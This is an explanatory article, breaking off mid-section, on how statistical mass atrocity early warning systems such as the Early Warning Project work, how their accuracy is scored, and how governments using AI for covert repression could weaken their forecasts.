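# Mass atrocity early warning and AI-enabled covert repression

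## What atrocity early warning does and what covert repression would change

Mass atrocity early warning is the practice of estimating where large-scale violence against civilians is likely to begin, so that governments, international bodies and aid groups can act before it does. Some estimates come from the judgement of country specialists. Others come from statistical systems that compare each country's present condition with the earlier condition of countries that went on to suffer mass killings, and rank countries by the resemblance. The Early Warning Project, a prominent public system run jointly by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has issued a ranking every year since 2014. Myanmar, Chad, Sudan and India head the 2025–26 list in its *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*.

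Any such ranking depends on what outsiders can learn about a country, including how many people died in battle, whether soldiers attempted a coup, and how freely scholars who study the country think its people can speak. A government that hides or falsifies those facts may lower its rank without lowering the danger. Artificial intelligence gives governments new ways to watch people and shape what the world hears about them, and it is unclear how well early warning would still work if governments used it this way.

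### What the forecasts are about

The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and a United Nations convention made it a crime in 1948. The convention covers five kinds of act, from killing to the forcible transfer of children, when the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". It omits political groups because the Soviet Union and its allies rejected a draft that included them. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) uses the term "politicide" for the mass murder of people whom the perpetrators single out mainly for their opposition to the regime. Harff's example is the 1987 Anfal campaign in Iraq, which struck the mostly rural supporters of two Kurdish parties while many Kurds served in the Iraqi army and bureaucracy.

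"Mass atrocity" has no legal definition. The term usually covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Fundamentals of Genocide and Mass Atrocity Prevention* (2016) describes their common core as "large-scale, systematic violence against civilian populations".

The Early Warning Project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* explains that forecasters need a narrower definition, because without a fixed target they can neither build a model nor check its accuracy. The project forecasts mass killings, in which an armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians within 12 months, targeting them as members of a particular group. The killers may be soldiers, rebels or militiamen, and the victims may share a religion, a party, a social class or just a home district. Deaths from starvation, forced relocation and forced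 labour also count as deliberate if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected widespread death.

The two definitions classify some events differently. Harff classes the persecution of Iran's Baha'i religious minority under Ayatollah Khomeini as genocide, despite a death toll of about 900, because the policy was sustained and aimed at destroying the group. Under the Early Warning Project's rule, those deaths would not count as a mass killing even if they had all occurred in a single year. Conversely, a militia that killed 1,000 villagers for their ethnicity in one week would meet the project's rule, but Harff leaves out brief massacres. A model trained on Harff's list will therefore predict somewhat different events from one trained on the project's list, and a government that kills slowly and in small numbers is more likely to appear on Harff's list.

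The Early Warning Project accepts a rule with that gap partly because genocides are rare. According to its *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide*, Harff had found only 36 episodes between 1955 and 1997, even with politicides included, too few for a model to learn much from. The staff also wanted to avoid political fights over the word "genocide". Finally, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, which observers can seldom prove until the violence is far advanced and it is too late for prevention.

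The model also predicts only the onset of new mass killings, so Myanmar's rank reflects the risk of another mass killing on top of those already under way. It covers only killings within one country. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) therefore leaves out Russian attacks on civilians in Ukraine and civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas, because the project says it can forecast domestic killing more reliably.

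Some forecasters object to thresholds altogether. In an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), the peace researcher Håvard Hegre points out that a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year would separate the 2020 fighting in northern Nigeria from that in Mali and Burkina Faso, though the conflicts may not differ in kind. At the time, Hegre's project, ViEWS, forecast whether at least 25 people would die in a country in a given month, but Hegre would rather predict the monthly number of deaths. That would make better use of the available data, but it would also depend more on timely death counts, which are among the first things a secretive government tries to withhold.

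### Risk assessment and early warning

Zapata and colleagues observe that people use "early warning" for everything from ten-year statistical forecasts to text messages sent by villagers in danger. Risk assessment estimates which countries are in danger over the coming years, while early warning in the strict sense estimates when and where violence will break out over weeks or months. *Systematic Early Warning of Humanitarian Emergencies* (Gurr and Harff 1998) gave this distinction a theoretical basis. It attributed genocide and politicide to background conditions such as political upheaval, intervening conditions such as splits within the elite, and a short-term rise in "accelerators", events that push a tense situation towards violence. Risk assessment uses the background conditions, while accelerators matter most for early warning.

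Despite its name, the Early Warning Project's ranking is a risk assessment. The 2024–25 edition, published in December 2024, assessed risk over two years. It used data from 2023, so it did not reflect Bangladesh's crackdown on protesters or the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria, both in 2024. Such a list can help a diplomat choose which countries to study closely, but it cannot show that killing will start next month in a particular province.

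The two jobs also differ in how exposed they are to concealment, and early warning looks easier to disrupt because it depends on fresh reports. Ashleigh Landau of the museum explains in *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment* that infant mortality and ethnic make-up change little from one year to the next, whereas a coup attempt can move a country up the ranking. Slow-changing traits are called structural indicators. A government may hide a massacre for some months, but it can hardly hide a structural indicator such as the size of its population.

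### How to score a forecast of something rare

The base rate of new mass killings, meaning the share of countries where one begins in a given year, is about 1.4 percent, or roughly two countries, according to the Early Warning Project. Even countries near the top of the ranking have low estimated risks. Landau puts Afghanistan, first in the 2023–24 list, at 6.5 percent. India's estimate in the December 2025 list was 7.5 percent, the highest for any country without a mass killing already in progress, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

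The accuracy of early warning models is hard to judge because new mass atrocities are rare. Suppose a model ranks 160 countries by risk and its users flag the top 20. Mass atrocities then begin in two countries, ranked 8th and 50th.

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 139 | 140 |
| Total | 2 | 158 | 160 |

The model classified 140 of the 160 countries correctly, or 87.5 percent. Flagging no countries would have been correct for 158 of them, or almost 99 percent, but would have given no warning. Forecasters therefore use measures other than accuracy.

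Sensitivity is the share of actual onsets that the model had flagged, which here is one of two, or 50 percent. Precision is the share of flags that were followed by an onset, which here is one of 20, or 5 percent. Raising one tends to lower the other. If users flag the top 50 countries, sensitivity rises to 100 percent, but there are 48 false alarms and precision drops to 4 percent. Real models have the same trade-off. According to the Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model*, the project's model produces twenty false alarms for every onset when the cut-off is 4 percent risk.

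AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen onset case above a randomly chosen non-onset case. In the example, pairing the 2 countries that had an onset with the 158 that did not gives 316 pairs. The country ranked 8th is above 151 of the 158 countries without an onset, and the country ranked 50th is above 110, so the AUROC is (151 + 110) / 316, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The forecast has an AUROC of 0.83 even though 19 in 20 of its flags were wrong.

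### Covert repression and three uses of AI

Covert repression is state coercion carried out so that outsiders, and often the wider public, cannot readily see it or attribute it. It is much older than AI. Governments can run secret prisons, make people disappear, expel foreign journalists and cut off the internet without AI. AI-enabled repression is the narrower case in which a government uses AI for at least one of three purposes.

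- Surveillance, or watching people: China's use of facial recognition and bulk data analysis on the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang is the usual example.
- Targeting, or choosing whom to detain or attack: the Israeli military's "Gospel" system, which generates targets in Gaza, is one that Just Security, an online forum on law and security, discusses. The killing of civilians in that war falls outside the mass killing forecasts, as a cross-border case.
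- Information control, or shaping what people know: AI adds fabricated images, video and text to the older tools of censorship, blackouts and propaganda.

These uses can remove some of the signs that analysts look for. Harff argues that early warning must detect signals of intent before news of widespread killing arrives. Her examples include hate propaganda by elites, repression far out of proportion to what the opposition has done, and security forces that ignore isolated killings. A government with good surveillance can turn to preventive repression, which is coercion that stops opposition before it becomes visible, for instance by arresting organisers before a protest. The protest then doesn't happen, so there is no violent crackdown to alert outsiders.

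Existing checklists were slow to account for technology. The United Nations' 2014 framework for analysing atrocity risk lists eight indicators of a perpetrator's capacity to commit atrocities and fourteen of preparation for them. In Just Security's *Early Warning in Atrocity Scenarios Must Account for the Effects of Technology*, Federica D'Alessandra and Ross Gildea found that none of these indicators dealt with technology. They treat growing surveillance of a vulnerable group as a possible warning sign in its own right, but caution that the mere presence of a technology proves little, since many peaceful cities have cameras.

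### Three ways a warning can fail

A signal is suppressed when abuse takes place but no usable report of it gets out. Suppression lowers the detection probability, which is the chance that outsiders learn of an ongoing atrocity within a given time. The Early Warning Project acknowledges that its data may not fully reflect conditions where governments keep observers out, and names Afghanistan, Myanmar, Ethiopia, North Korea and Xinjiang. Bangladesh ranked 13th in the project's 2024–25 list, with a risk of 4.9 percent. In the project's online tool, changing a single input so that political killings count as systematic and approved by top leaders moves Bangladesh up to 6th and raises its risk to 8 percent. That input is an expert-coded indicator, a yearly score that country specialists assign to something no one can count directly. If leaders concealed such killings well enough to mislead the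 specialists, the estimated risk would stay at the lower figure.

Distortion differs from missing information because analysts do receive a signal, but it is wrong. An official statistic may be false, or a fabricated video may blame the opposition for a massacre. D'Alessandra and Gildea warn that perpetrators can also dispute genuine evidence by mixing it with manipulated material. Analysts often know when reports from a region have stopped and can allow for the gap, but nothing alerts them to a false signal.

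Governments can also practice substitution, shifting from a watched form of abuse to a less watched one that the model does not count, such as from massacre to mass detention. Venezuela shows how a model can be right about the risk of mass killing and still give no warning of other grave abuses, though its case does not especially involve secrecy or AI. In 2020, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that its government had committed crimes against humanity, including murder, torture and enforced disappearance. Yet the country ranked only 81st in the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 list. Its low rank is mostly due to its region, since mass killings have been rarer in the Americas, but the project also notes that Venezuela's abuses had not included large-scale killing.

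Suppression can also raise a model's accuracy scores. Suppose that in the invented example the killing in the country ranked 50th never comes to light. The only recorded onset is then in a flagged country, so measured sensitivity rises from 50 to 100 percent and the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.96, although the model has not improved. Good test results therefore cannot by themselves show that a model copes with concealment.

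### Four answers

Researchers and practitioners hold, or could hold, four views of what AI-enabled covert repression will do to early warning.

1. Structural indicators, which governments can hardly hide, carry enough of the forecast to keep the models robust.
2. The models will go blind, because they also need reports and expert scores that a capable government can suppress or distort.
3. New sensors and AI will help the watchers more than the perpetrators.
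4. Detection was never the bottleneck, because those with the power to act ignore the warnings they already get.

Researchers can separate the first two by removing or falsifying a model's vulnerable indicators and measuring how much its forecasts deteriorate. The third is harder to settle. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) lists the same technologies as tools for surveilling activists and for documenting early warning signs. More documentation may not make people safer. *The Myth of ICT's Protective Effect in Mass Atrocity Response*, a post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports little evidence that information technology had prevented atrocities or protected people from them.

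Past cases support the fourth. The Early Warning Project says that warnings about the Rohingya in Myanmar, South Sudan and Ethiopia did not prompt enough early action. Clionadh Raleigh, who founded the conflict data organisation ACLED, argues in the collection by Zapata and colleagues that the world already knows where conflicts are and that this makes little difference to the response. In the same volume, the psychologist Paul Slovic offers one reason, which is that in experiments people's concern for victims grows more and more slowly as the numbers rise, and sometimes collapses. All of this evidence comes from atrocities that outsiders knew about. It shows that detection is not enough to bring a response, but leaves open whether a response could happen without detection.

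## How the forecasting models work and what data they read

The main statistical models of mass killing all learn from past cases, but they differ in which countries they compare and how far ahead they look. Some also rely much more than others on facts that a government could hide, which makes it easier for a government to mislead their forecasts.

### Harff's six risk factors

The CIA commissioned Harff's 2003 study in 1998, in response to a Clinton administration initiative on early warning of genocide. Harff borrowed its design from epidemiology, where researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not. The study covered 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide began during 35 of them, and Harff looked for traits that had set those 35 apart a year before the killing started. The study excluded stable countries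 because it aimed to explain why such a crisis led to genocide in Rwanda but not in Liberia.

Six traits made it into the final model.

| Risk factor | Measure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Political upheaval | Severity of wars and regime crises, summed over the previous 15 years | 1.70 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide | Any since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Exclusionary ideology | Rulers hold a doctrine that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people | 2.55 |
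| Autocracy | Score on a standard scale of political institutions | 3.50 |
| Minority elite | Leaders come mainly from an ethnic minority, and their identity is a source of conflict | 2.56 |
| Low trade openness | Exports plus imports as a share of GDP | 2.58 |

An odds ratio of 3.5 means that the odds of genocide were 3.5 times as high in crises with that trait as in crises without it. Upheaval and trade vary by degree, so their ratios compare countries at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

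Harff estimated these effects with logistic regression, the method that the Early Warning Project also uses now. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Each trait adds a fixed amount, its coefficient, to the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of an onset, each x is a country's value on one input, and each β is the coefficient for that input. Harff estimated that a country in crisis with none of the six risk factors had a 2.8 percent chance of genocide, a log-odds of −3.55. Autocracy adds 1.22 to the log-odds and raises the chance to 9 percent. A minority elite adds another 0.94 and raises it to 20 percent. With all six factors, which only Iraq had in 2001, the chance is 90 percent, with a margin of error from 66 to 98 percent.

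Most of these facts are hard to hide. Harff judged each elite's ideology and ethnic make-up from standard political handbooks and other public sources, and a second team repeated the coding as a check. A bigger weakness is that the model applies only to countries already in crisis. That suited the historical record, since all but one of the 37 episodes on Harff's full list, which counts two repeat episodes separately, began during or just after a war or regime collapse. The exception was Syria in 1981, where the Muslim Brotherhood's revolt was too small to count as a revolutionary war. A government that used surveillance to break up opposition before it grew into a revolt might kill many people without ever being among the countries the model compares.

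### Yearly forecasts

Goldsmith and colleagues (2013), of the Atrocity Forecasting Project, produced 16 annual lists of countries at risk of an onset. They built each list only from earlier years' data, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. According to *Data analytics to support early warning and early action to prevent mass atrocities* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a review of 70 studies, the project's predictors included political assassinations, elections, changes to political institutions and general instability. A government can disguise an assassination, unlike an election, which is public. The project later made real-time forecasts. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) assessed those for 2011–15 and issued new ones starting in 2016.

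Khan and colleagues found no agreement in the field about which predictors or methods work best. Some of the disagreement may arise because studies compare different sets of countries. Harff found that ethnic diversity by itself did not separate the crises that led to genocide from those that did not. The Early Warning Project, which compares nearly all countries, listed ethnic diversity among the strongest predictors in 2020. Both findings could be true if diverse countries are more likely to fall into crisis.

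*A New Statistical Approach to Assessing Risks of State-Led Mass Killing* (2014) describes the Early Warning Project's original method, which averaged the forecasts of three models. The first was Harff's model with an added input, the predicted probability of political instability, which made its estimates respond faster to change. The second, an "elite threat" model, had only two inputs, a forecast of civil war and a forecast of coup attempts. It was based on the theory that governments usually turn to mass killing when they fear losing power. The third applied a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to the variables from the other two models.

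### The Early Warning Project's regression

In 2017 the Early Warning Project replaced its three models with a single logistic regression. According to its *Methodology*, staff had tested several algorithms on past data and chose this one because its accuracy compared well with the alternatives and its results were fairly easy to interpret. The new model also covers killings by rebels and militias, which the old ones left out.

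The danger with such a regression is overfitting, in which a model picks up patterns that arose by chance. Between 1994 and 2020 the Early Warning Project counted only 33 onsets in more than 4,000 country-years, about one for each input. With so few cases, an odd trait that several of those countries happened to share could look like a warning sign. The project therefore uses elastic-net regularization, which penalises large coefficients. In its standard form, the algorithm chooses the coefficients that minimise

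−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ [α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ²]

The first sum measures how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the record across N country-years, where y is 1 if an onset followed and 0 if not. The remaining terms form a penalty, with λ setting its overall strength and α, which lies between 0 and 1, setting the mix of its two parts. The absolute-value part shrinks weak coefficients to zero, which removes inputs that add little. The squared part shrinks large coefficients and tends to spread weight across related inputs, such as censorship and freedom of discussion.

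Spreading a model's weight across related inputs gives some protection against concealment, because the others still count if one is false. This protects less when the same specialists score all the inputs and a government has misled those specialists.

The penalty does not make the rankings stable either. South Sudan jumped from 86th to 18th in the 2024–25 list although its data had barely changed, and the Early Warning Project attributes the jump to minor changes in the model. A sudden change in a country's rank is therefore weak evidence that anything has happened there.

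The Early Warning Project forecasts the two calendar years after the year of its data, so the 2025–26 list uses data from 2024. The project chose two years partly because onsets are less rare in a longer window, and partly to give governments time to plan and act. But much of that time is gone before anyone sees the results. The project's *Summary Handout* (2025) for the current list is dated 15 December 2025, nearly halfway through the window.

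The Early Warning Project also says that its data sources must be public, regularly updated and available for nearly all countries, and must go back at least to 1960. Staff try to avoid sources whose coders might have scored a country's past differently because they knew that a mass killing had followed. No data on "dangerous speech" meet these rules, so the model omits hate propaganda, one of Harff's signals of intent, even where leaders broadcast it openly.

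### Which inputs carry the most weight

The project publishes its coefficients on GitHub. Its methodology page links higher risk to a large population, high infant mortality, a history of mass killing, a coup attempt within the last five years, and many battle-related deaths. It also links higher risk to political killings that leaders approve of, civil liberties that vary by region, and some social groups monopolizing power.

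The 2024–25 report gives a rough idea of which of these factors matter most for countries at the top of the list. The Early Warning Project names the factors that contributed most to the estimate for each of eight high-risk countries, including Chad and South Sudan. A history of mass killing appears for all eight, coup attempts and battle-related deaths for four each, political killings for three, and population and infant mortality for two each. These are a few extreme cases, and a different set of countries could give another order. Still, the tally suggests that countries rank at the top mostly because of violence and coups, which somebody had to record, and less because of structural indicators such as population and infant mortality.

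The project's Bangladesh example, in which the estimate rose from 4.9 to 8 percent, gives the approximate size of the coefficient for political killings. In log-odds, the estimate rose by about 0.5, from −2.97 to −2.44, which means this single input multiplies the odds of a new mass killing by about 1.7.

### Systems that look months ahead

Short-horizon systems use event data, records of individual incidents such as killings or protests, compiled mostly from news and local reports. VIEWS estimates how many people will die in battle. PRIO quotes the project's leader, Håvard Hegre, as calling the results "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties".

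The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025–2026 Technical Report* (2025) adapts the VIEWS method to election violence. Researchers sort the inputs into broad themes, train a separate machine-learning model on each, and combine the models' predictions into a weighted average. They choose the weights with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets and repeatedly recombines the most successful ones.

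Forecasts of battle deaths can miss mass killing even when it is not concealed. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that counts deaths in organised violence, separates fighting that involves a state from "one-sided violence", the deliberate killing of civilians. If soldiers kill unarmed villagers who do not fight back, the deaths do not count as battle deaths. PRIO's overview of the UCDP data uses the same categories.

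Concealment is another problem because these systems use recent violence to predict future violence. If reports stop, recorded deaths fall, and the forecast may fall too unless the modellers treat the lack of reports as missing data rather than as evidence of peace.

### Who could hide or alter the inputs

The Early Warning Project's 2025–26 handout lists 30 inputs, arranged by subject. How each input is produced matters more for concealment than its subject does.

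| Kind of data | Inputs | Who could hide or alter the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic and economic statistics (4) | Infant mortality, population, growth in GDP per person, ethnic diversity | Statistical offices and the ministries that control them |
| Public facts (5) | Region, whether the country is new, years since independence, acceptance of a human rights protocol, coup attempts | Almost nobody, except in the case of failed coups |
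| Expert-coded indicators (14) | Thirteen scores from V-Dem, plus the share of the population that faces discrimination | Governments, by controlling what specialists can learn |
| Conflict deaths (1) | Battle-related deaths | Armies, rebels and anyone who can keep reporters out |
| The project's record of mass killings (6) | Any since 1945, their average yearly rate, a recent onset, the number under way, and two inputs on whom they target | The killers, and officials who block investigators |

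Statistics are the safest inputs. International bodies publish them, but much of the raw information comes from governments, which can delay or falsify it. Governments would gain little by doing so, because the genuine figures change slowly. The Early Warning Project's *Data Dictionary* (2022) notes that the project carried old infant mortality values forward when its source stopped at 2015. GDP growth is easier to inflate, but the project does not name it among the main risk factors.

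A government cannot hide its region or its age, but it may keep a failed coup quiet or invent one to justify a purge. Better surveillance could also prevent coup attempts altogether. The country's estimated risk would then fall without any deception, even if the danger to civilians did not.

**Expert scores.** Most of the expert scores come from a research project called Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem). Some cover formal acts that a government can hardly keep secret, such as banning a party or passing a law that weakens the courts. Political killings are easier to hide, and the way the Early Warning Project uses V-Dem's score for them makes concealment easier still. According to the data dictionary, the input equals 1 only in V-Dem's worst category, in which killings are systematic and top leaders typically incite and approve them. Every lesser category counts as 0. A government could therefore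 get a 0 without hiding any killings, as long as specialists could not trace the orders to top leaders.

One such judgement can change a country's estimate. V-Dem's specialists concluded that political killings in Venezuela were not systematic in 2016 or 2017. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* (2018) says that this coding is open to dispute and that the opposite answer would have raised Venezuela's estimate. The next year, according to *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–20* (2019), a change in V-Dem's score for men's freedom of movement was the main reason that Ethiopia rose 22 places and Turkey fell 16. The project no longer lists that score as an input, but it still lists thirteen others from V-Dem.

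Another V-Dem score can make a country look safer when repression spreads, because it measures whether a government respects civil liberties equally across the country, not how much it respects them. According to the Early Warning Project, Burundi's estimated risk fell when V-Dem judged that the country's treatment of civil liberties no longer varied by region. If a government extended the surveillance of one troubled province to the whole country, this input could likewise move towards lower risk.

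**Conflict deaths.** The figures come from PRIO for the years up to 2008 and from UCDP after that. Both sides in a war have reasons to conceal their losses and the harm they do to civilians, and either can keep journalists out of territory it holds. But the model uses the logarithm of the number of deaths, so a partial undercount has a limited effect. If a government hides a quarter of 1,000 deaths, the input drops from 6.9 to 6.6. If it hides 90 percent of them, the input drops to 4.6, and only complete concealment brings it to zero. Many other models also use these data. Khan and colleagues found that about 44 percent of the studies they reviewed relied on three data sources, UCDP and PRIO among them, so a gap in one source can distort several forecasts at once.

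The record of mass killings is the only dataset that the Early Warning Project maintains itself. Perpetrators cannot edit it, but they can hide the evidence that staff need to add a case. Adding a case can take years even without much secrecy. The project first recorded a 2019 onset in Burkina Faso in its 2024–25 assessment, and the country rose from 29th to 6th, mainly for that reason and because V-Dem now reported a ban on some parties. Had the project recorded the killing at the time, Burkina Faso would probably have ranked higher in the years between. A mass killing that stays hidden could lower a country's estimated risk indefinitely, because the model counts any mass killing since 1945, however long ago it happened. It would also be missing from the data that the project uses to estimate the model's coefficients. A country gains less from hiding a new mass killing if its earlier ones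 are already well known.

### How repression pushes an estimate both ways

Covert repression can raise or lower a country's estimated risk. If specialists notice that a government has tightened censorship or crushed independent organisations, the estimate tends to rise. The Republic of the Congo rose 13 places in the 2019–20 ranking after its scores for religious freedom and freedom of discussion fell, its judiciary's powers changed, and political killings worsened, according to the Early Warning Project. Hidden political killings and uncounted battle deaths lower the estimate. When a government kills in secret and silences the press to hide it, the net effect depends on the model's coefficients.

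Repression and censorship scores may raise the estimate less than they appear to. The data dictionary counts civil society repression only when a government violently pursues all members of independent organisations and tries to "liquidate" the groups. Its examples are Stalinist Russia, Nazi Germany and Maoist China. A state that used AI to find and arrest a few key organisers would probably not meet that definition, so the input would stay at zero. Elastic-net regression can also drop an input entirely, so a worse censorship score raises the estimate only if censorship has a nonzero coefficient.

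Suppose a country's estimated risk would be 6 percent if outsiders knew all the facts. Its odds would be 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064, and the natural logarithm of those odds (the log-odds) would be about −2.75. The government conceals its killings of political opponents and keeps reporters away from the fighting, which together lower the estimated log-odds by 0.7 to −3.45, or a risk of about 3.1 percent. The Early Warning Project uses 4 percent as its benchmark for high risk because that figure tends to match the cut-off for its top 30. The country's estimated risk is now below that benchmark, although its people are in no less danger.

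The 0.7 is invented but plausible. In the Bangladesh example, political killings alone added about 0.5 to the log-odds, and losing that much would lower the hypothetical country's estimate to 3.7 percent, still under the benchmark. If the full 0.7 is lost but specialists also notice heavier censorship, which adds 0.3 to the log-odds, the estimate recovers to 4.1 percent and the country narrowly returns to the high-risk group.

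Concealment on this scale matters most for countries near the benchmark. Myanmar's estimate for 2024–25 was 10.1 percent, and subtracting 0.7 from its log-odds would still leave it at 5.3 percent.

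## Backtests and live forecasts

The harm concealment can do to a forecast depends partly on how accurate the forecast was to begin with. Researchers can measure accuracy with a backtest, in which they build the model on data up to some past year, forecast the years that followed, and compare the results with what happened. Or they can publish a live forecast and score it once the period is over. Backtests cover more cases, but the people who run them already know the outcomes, and so do many of the people who compiled the data.

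### The Early Warning Project's backtest

The Early Warning Project ran its main backtest in 2020. Its data consultant, Vincent Bauer, generated the forecasts that the model then in use would have given for each year since 1994. Bauer left out earlier years because the end of the Cold War had brought an unusual number of new mass killings. The test covers 4,169 country-years and 33 onsets of mass killing.

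| Measure | Model | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets in top-30 countries | 64% (21 of 33) | about 19% |
| Onsets in countries with a risk of 4% or more | 71% | about 19% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Precision at a risk of 4% or more | about 5% | under 2% |

A random list of 30 out of 160 countries would include 19 percent of onsets on average, so the model's 64 percent is more than three times what chance would give. But with only 33 onsets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 80 percent.

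Chance is also a weak baseline. In 18 of the 33 cases (55 percent), the new mass killing began while another was already under way in the same country. A list of every country with a known mass killing in progress might therefore have caught almost as many onsets as the top 30 did. That list could also have been shorter, since only 14 countries had a mass killing in progress at the end of 2023, according to the Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024). The model is most useful if it can predict the other 15 onsets, but the project gives no separate score for those.

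Correct flags never outnumber false alarms, whatever the threshold, and when it is low enough to catch 80 percent of onsets, fewer than 5 percent of flags are correct. Some false alarms are only mistimed, because the model tends to pick out dangerous periods of about five years, and a warning that comes a year too early counts as an error. Others are harder to judge. Sierra Leone's estimated risk stayed above 10 percent from 1994 to 2003 and peaked at 25 percent, but no new mass killing began, which was the most likely outcome even at the peak. Diplomats or peacekeepers may also have prevented some killings that the model had rightly predicted, and these would still count as false alarms.

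### Onsets without a score

Three of the twelve onsets missing from the top 30 occurred in countries that had no risk estimate: Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012. The model needs a value for every input, and the Early Warning Project's sources lacked some of them. These gaps left 150 country-years without an estimate, less than 4 percent of the total, but those country-years included 9 percent of the onsets. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the suspicion that data are often missing for the most dangerous places.

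The missing estimates also make the scores harder to interpret. If the three onsets in countries without estimates are excluded, 21 of the remaining 30, or 70 percent, occurred in countries ranked in the top 30. AUROC is calculated only from countries that have estimates, so those three onsets presumably do not lower the model's score of 0.85.

The project does not explain why the Syrian data were missing, and nothing suggests that Syria's government withheld them to escape a forecast. By 2020 the data were complete enough to score every country. But a missing estimate at least alerts users to a problem, and they cannot tell from a score alone that it is based on thin reporting.

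Data can also disappear for every country at once. In 2020, the project had to drop two inputs because their data became unavailable. This may have reduced accuracy only a little, since the model's other inputs overlap. But the published backtest covers only the reduced model. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the two inputs would have been a small, direct test of how well it forecasts when data are lost.

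The Early Warning Project promises updated results on its accuracy page, but in January 2025 the page still showed the 2020 analysis. Its December 2024 report adds only that, in any given year, about two in three countries that later had a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30.

### Why Harff's probabilities were too high

A model can rank countries well and still overestimate their risk. In the 2020 backtest, country-years with no onset in the next two years had an average estimate of 3 percent. Over some 4,000 country-years, that average implies at least 100 cases in which an onset follows within two years. The actual number was at most 66, because there were 33 onsets and each falls within the two-year window of only two forecasts.

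Hazlett, in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a much larger excess in Harff's 2003 model of genocide and politicide. The problem was Harff's choice of years to compare. Harff used data from the year before the killing began for each crisis that led to genocide, but from one year around the start of the crisis for each that did not.

This mixture does not suit either question a forecaster might ask. The first is whether genocide will happen at some point during a crisis. To answer it with Harff's method, an analyst would need to know in advance when the genocide would begin, in order to pick the right year of data. The second is whether genocide will begin next year, and here the model overpredicts about eightfold. Genocide began in 35 of more than 1,000 crisis-years, or less than 3.5 percent, but it followed 35 of the 126 observations in Harff's sample, or 28 percent. A standard logistic regression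 produces probabilities whose average equals the share of positive cases in its data, so the model's probabilities reflect the 28 percent rate.

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that contain too many positive cases. It lowers the model's constant term, β₀, and leaves the other coefficients alone:

corrected β₀ = β₀ − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (s / (1 − s))]

Here τ is the true share of positive cases and s is their share in the sample. With τ at 0.035 and s at 0.278, the correction subtracts about 2.36 from every country's log-odds. Harff's estimate would fall from 2.8 percent to about 0.3 percent for a crisis with none of the six risk factors, and from 90 percent to about 46 percent for a crisis with all six.

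Hazlett warns that even this correction would not repair the model, because it assumes the comparison years were chosen at random. Harff's sample contained no quiet years from crises that later led to genocide. The model was therefore never fitted to distinguish the last year before a genocide from a calmer year earlier in the same crisis, which is what someone watching a crisis needs to do.

Hazlett's solution was to ask only whether genocide would happen at some point in a crisis, and to take the data for every crisis from the year before it began. Two of Harff's six factors, earlier genocide and a minority elite, then lost their statistical significance. Dropping them hardly changed the results. With a 25 percent cut-off, the corrected model flagged 27 of 33 genocides, and 55 percent of its flags were right. (Hazlett also found a small slip in Harff's published odds ratio for autocracy,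 which should be 3.40, not 3.50.)

Hazlett then built a rival model on the theory that governments turn to genocide when they face a serious threat. Its added variables include whether the crisis began with a war, how much steel the country makes, and the interaction between army size and legal limits on the ruler. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the corrected Harff model, but part of that lead came from scoring the model on the same data used to fit it. When Hazlett repeatedly held back 18 crises at random and forecast them from the rest, the new model had 76 percent sensitivity and 62 percent precision, compared with 73 percent and 54 percent for the older model.

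A test on later events was less informative. Eighteen new crises began in the roughly eleven years after Harff's data ended, and none led to genocide. The two models had predicted 1.4 and 1.1 genocides. A genocide did begin in Darfur in 2003, but the dataset treated it as part of a Sudanese crisis that had begun in 1983 and had already led to an earlier genocide, so under the test's rules it could not count as a success or a failure.

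Forecasting the year of onset was much harder. Hazlett's model for that task, with a 10 percent cut-off, predicted 56 percent of genocides, and about one in five of its flags was correct. Of its 53 false alarms, 17 came before a genocide that eventually happened. Eight of those were for Iraq, which the model flagged every year from 1980 until the genocide began in 1988.

### A list published in advance

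The Atrocity Forecasting Project named 15 countries at risk of genocide or politicide in 2011–15, with the Central African Republic first. Goldsmith and Butcher scored the list in *Genocide Forecasting* after the period ended. Because genocide is rare and its classification disputed, they compared it with three records of what had happened. The first was warnings about particular countries from the United Nations special advisers on genocide prevention and the responsibility to protect. The second came from Genocide Watch, an advocacy group that places countries on a scale of stages leading to extermination. The third was the Political Instability Task Force's dataset, which follows Harff's definition.

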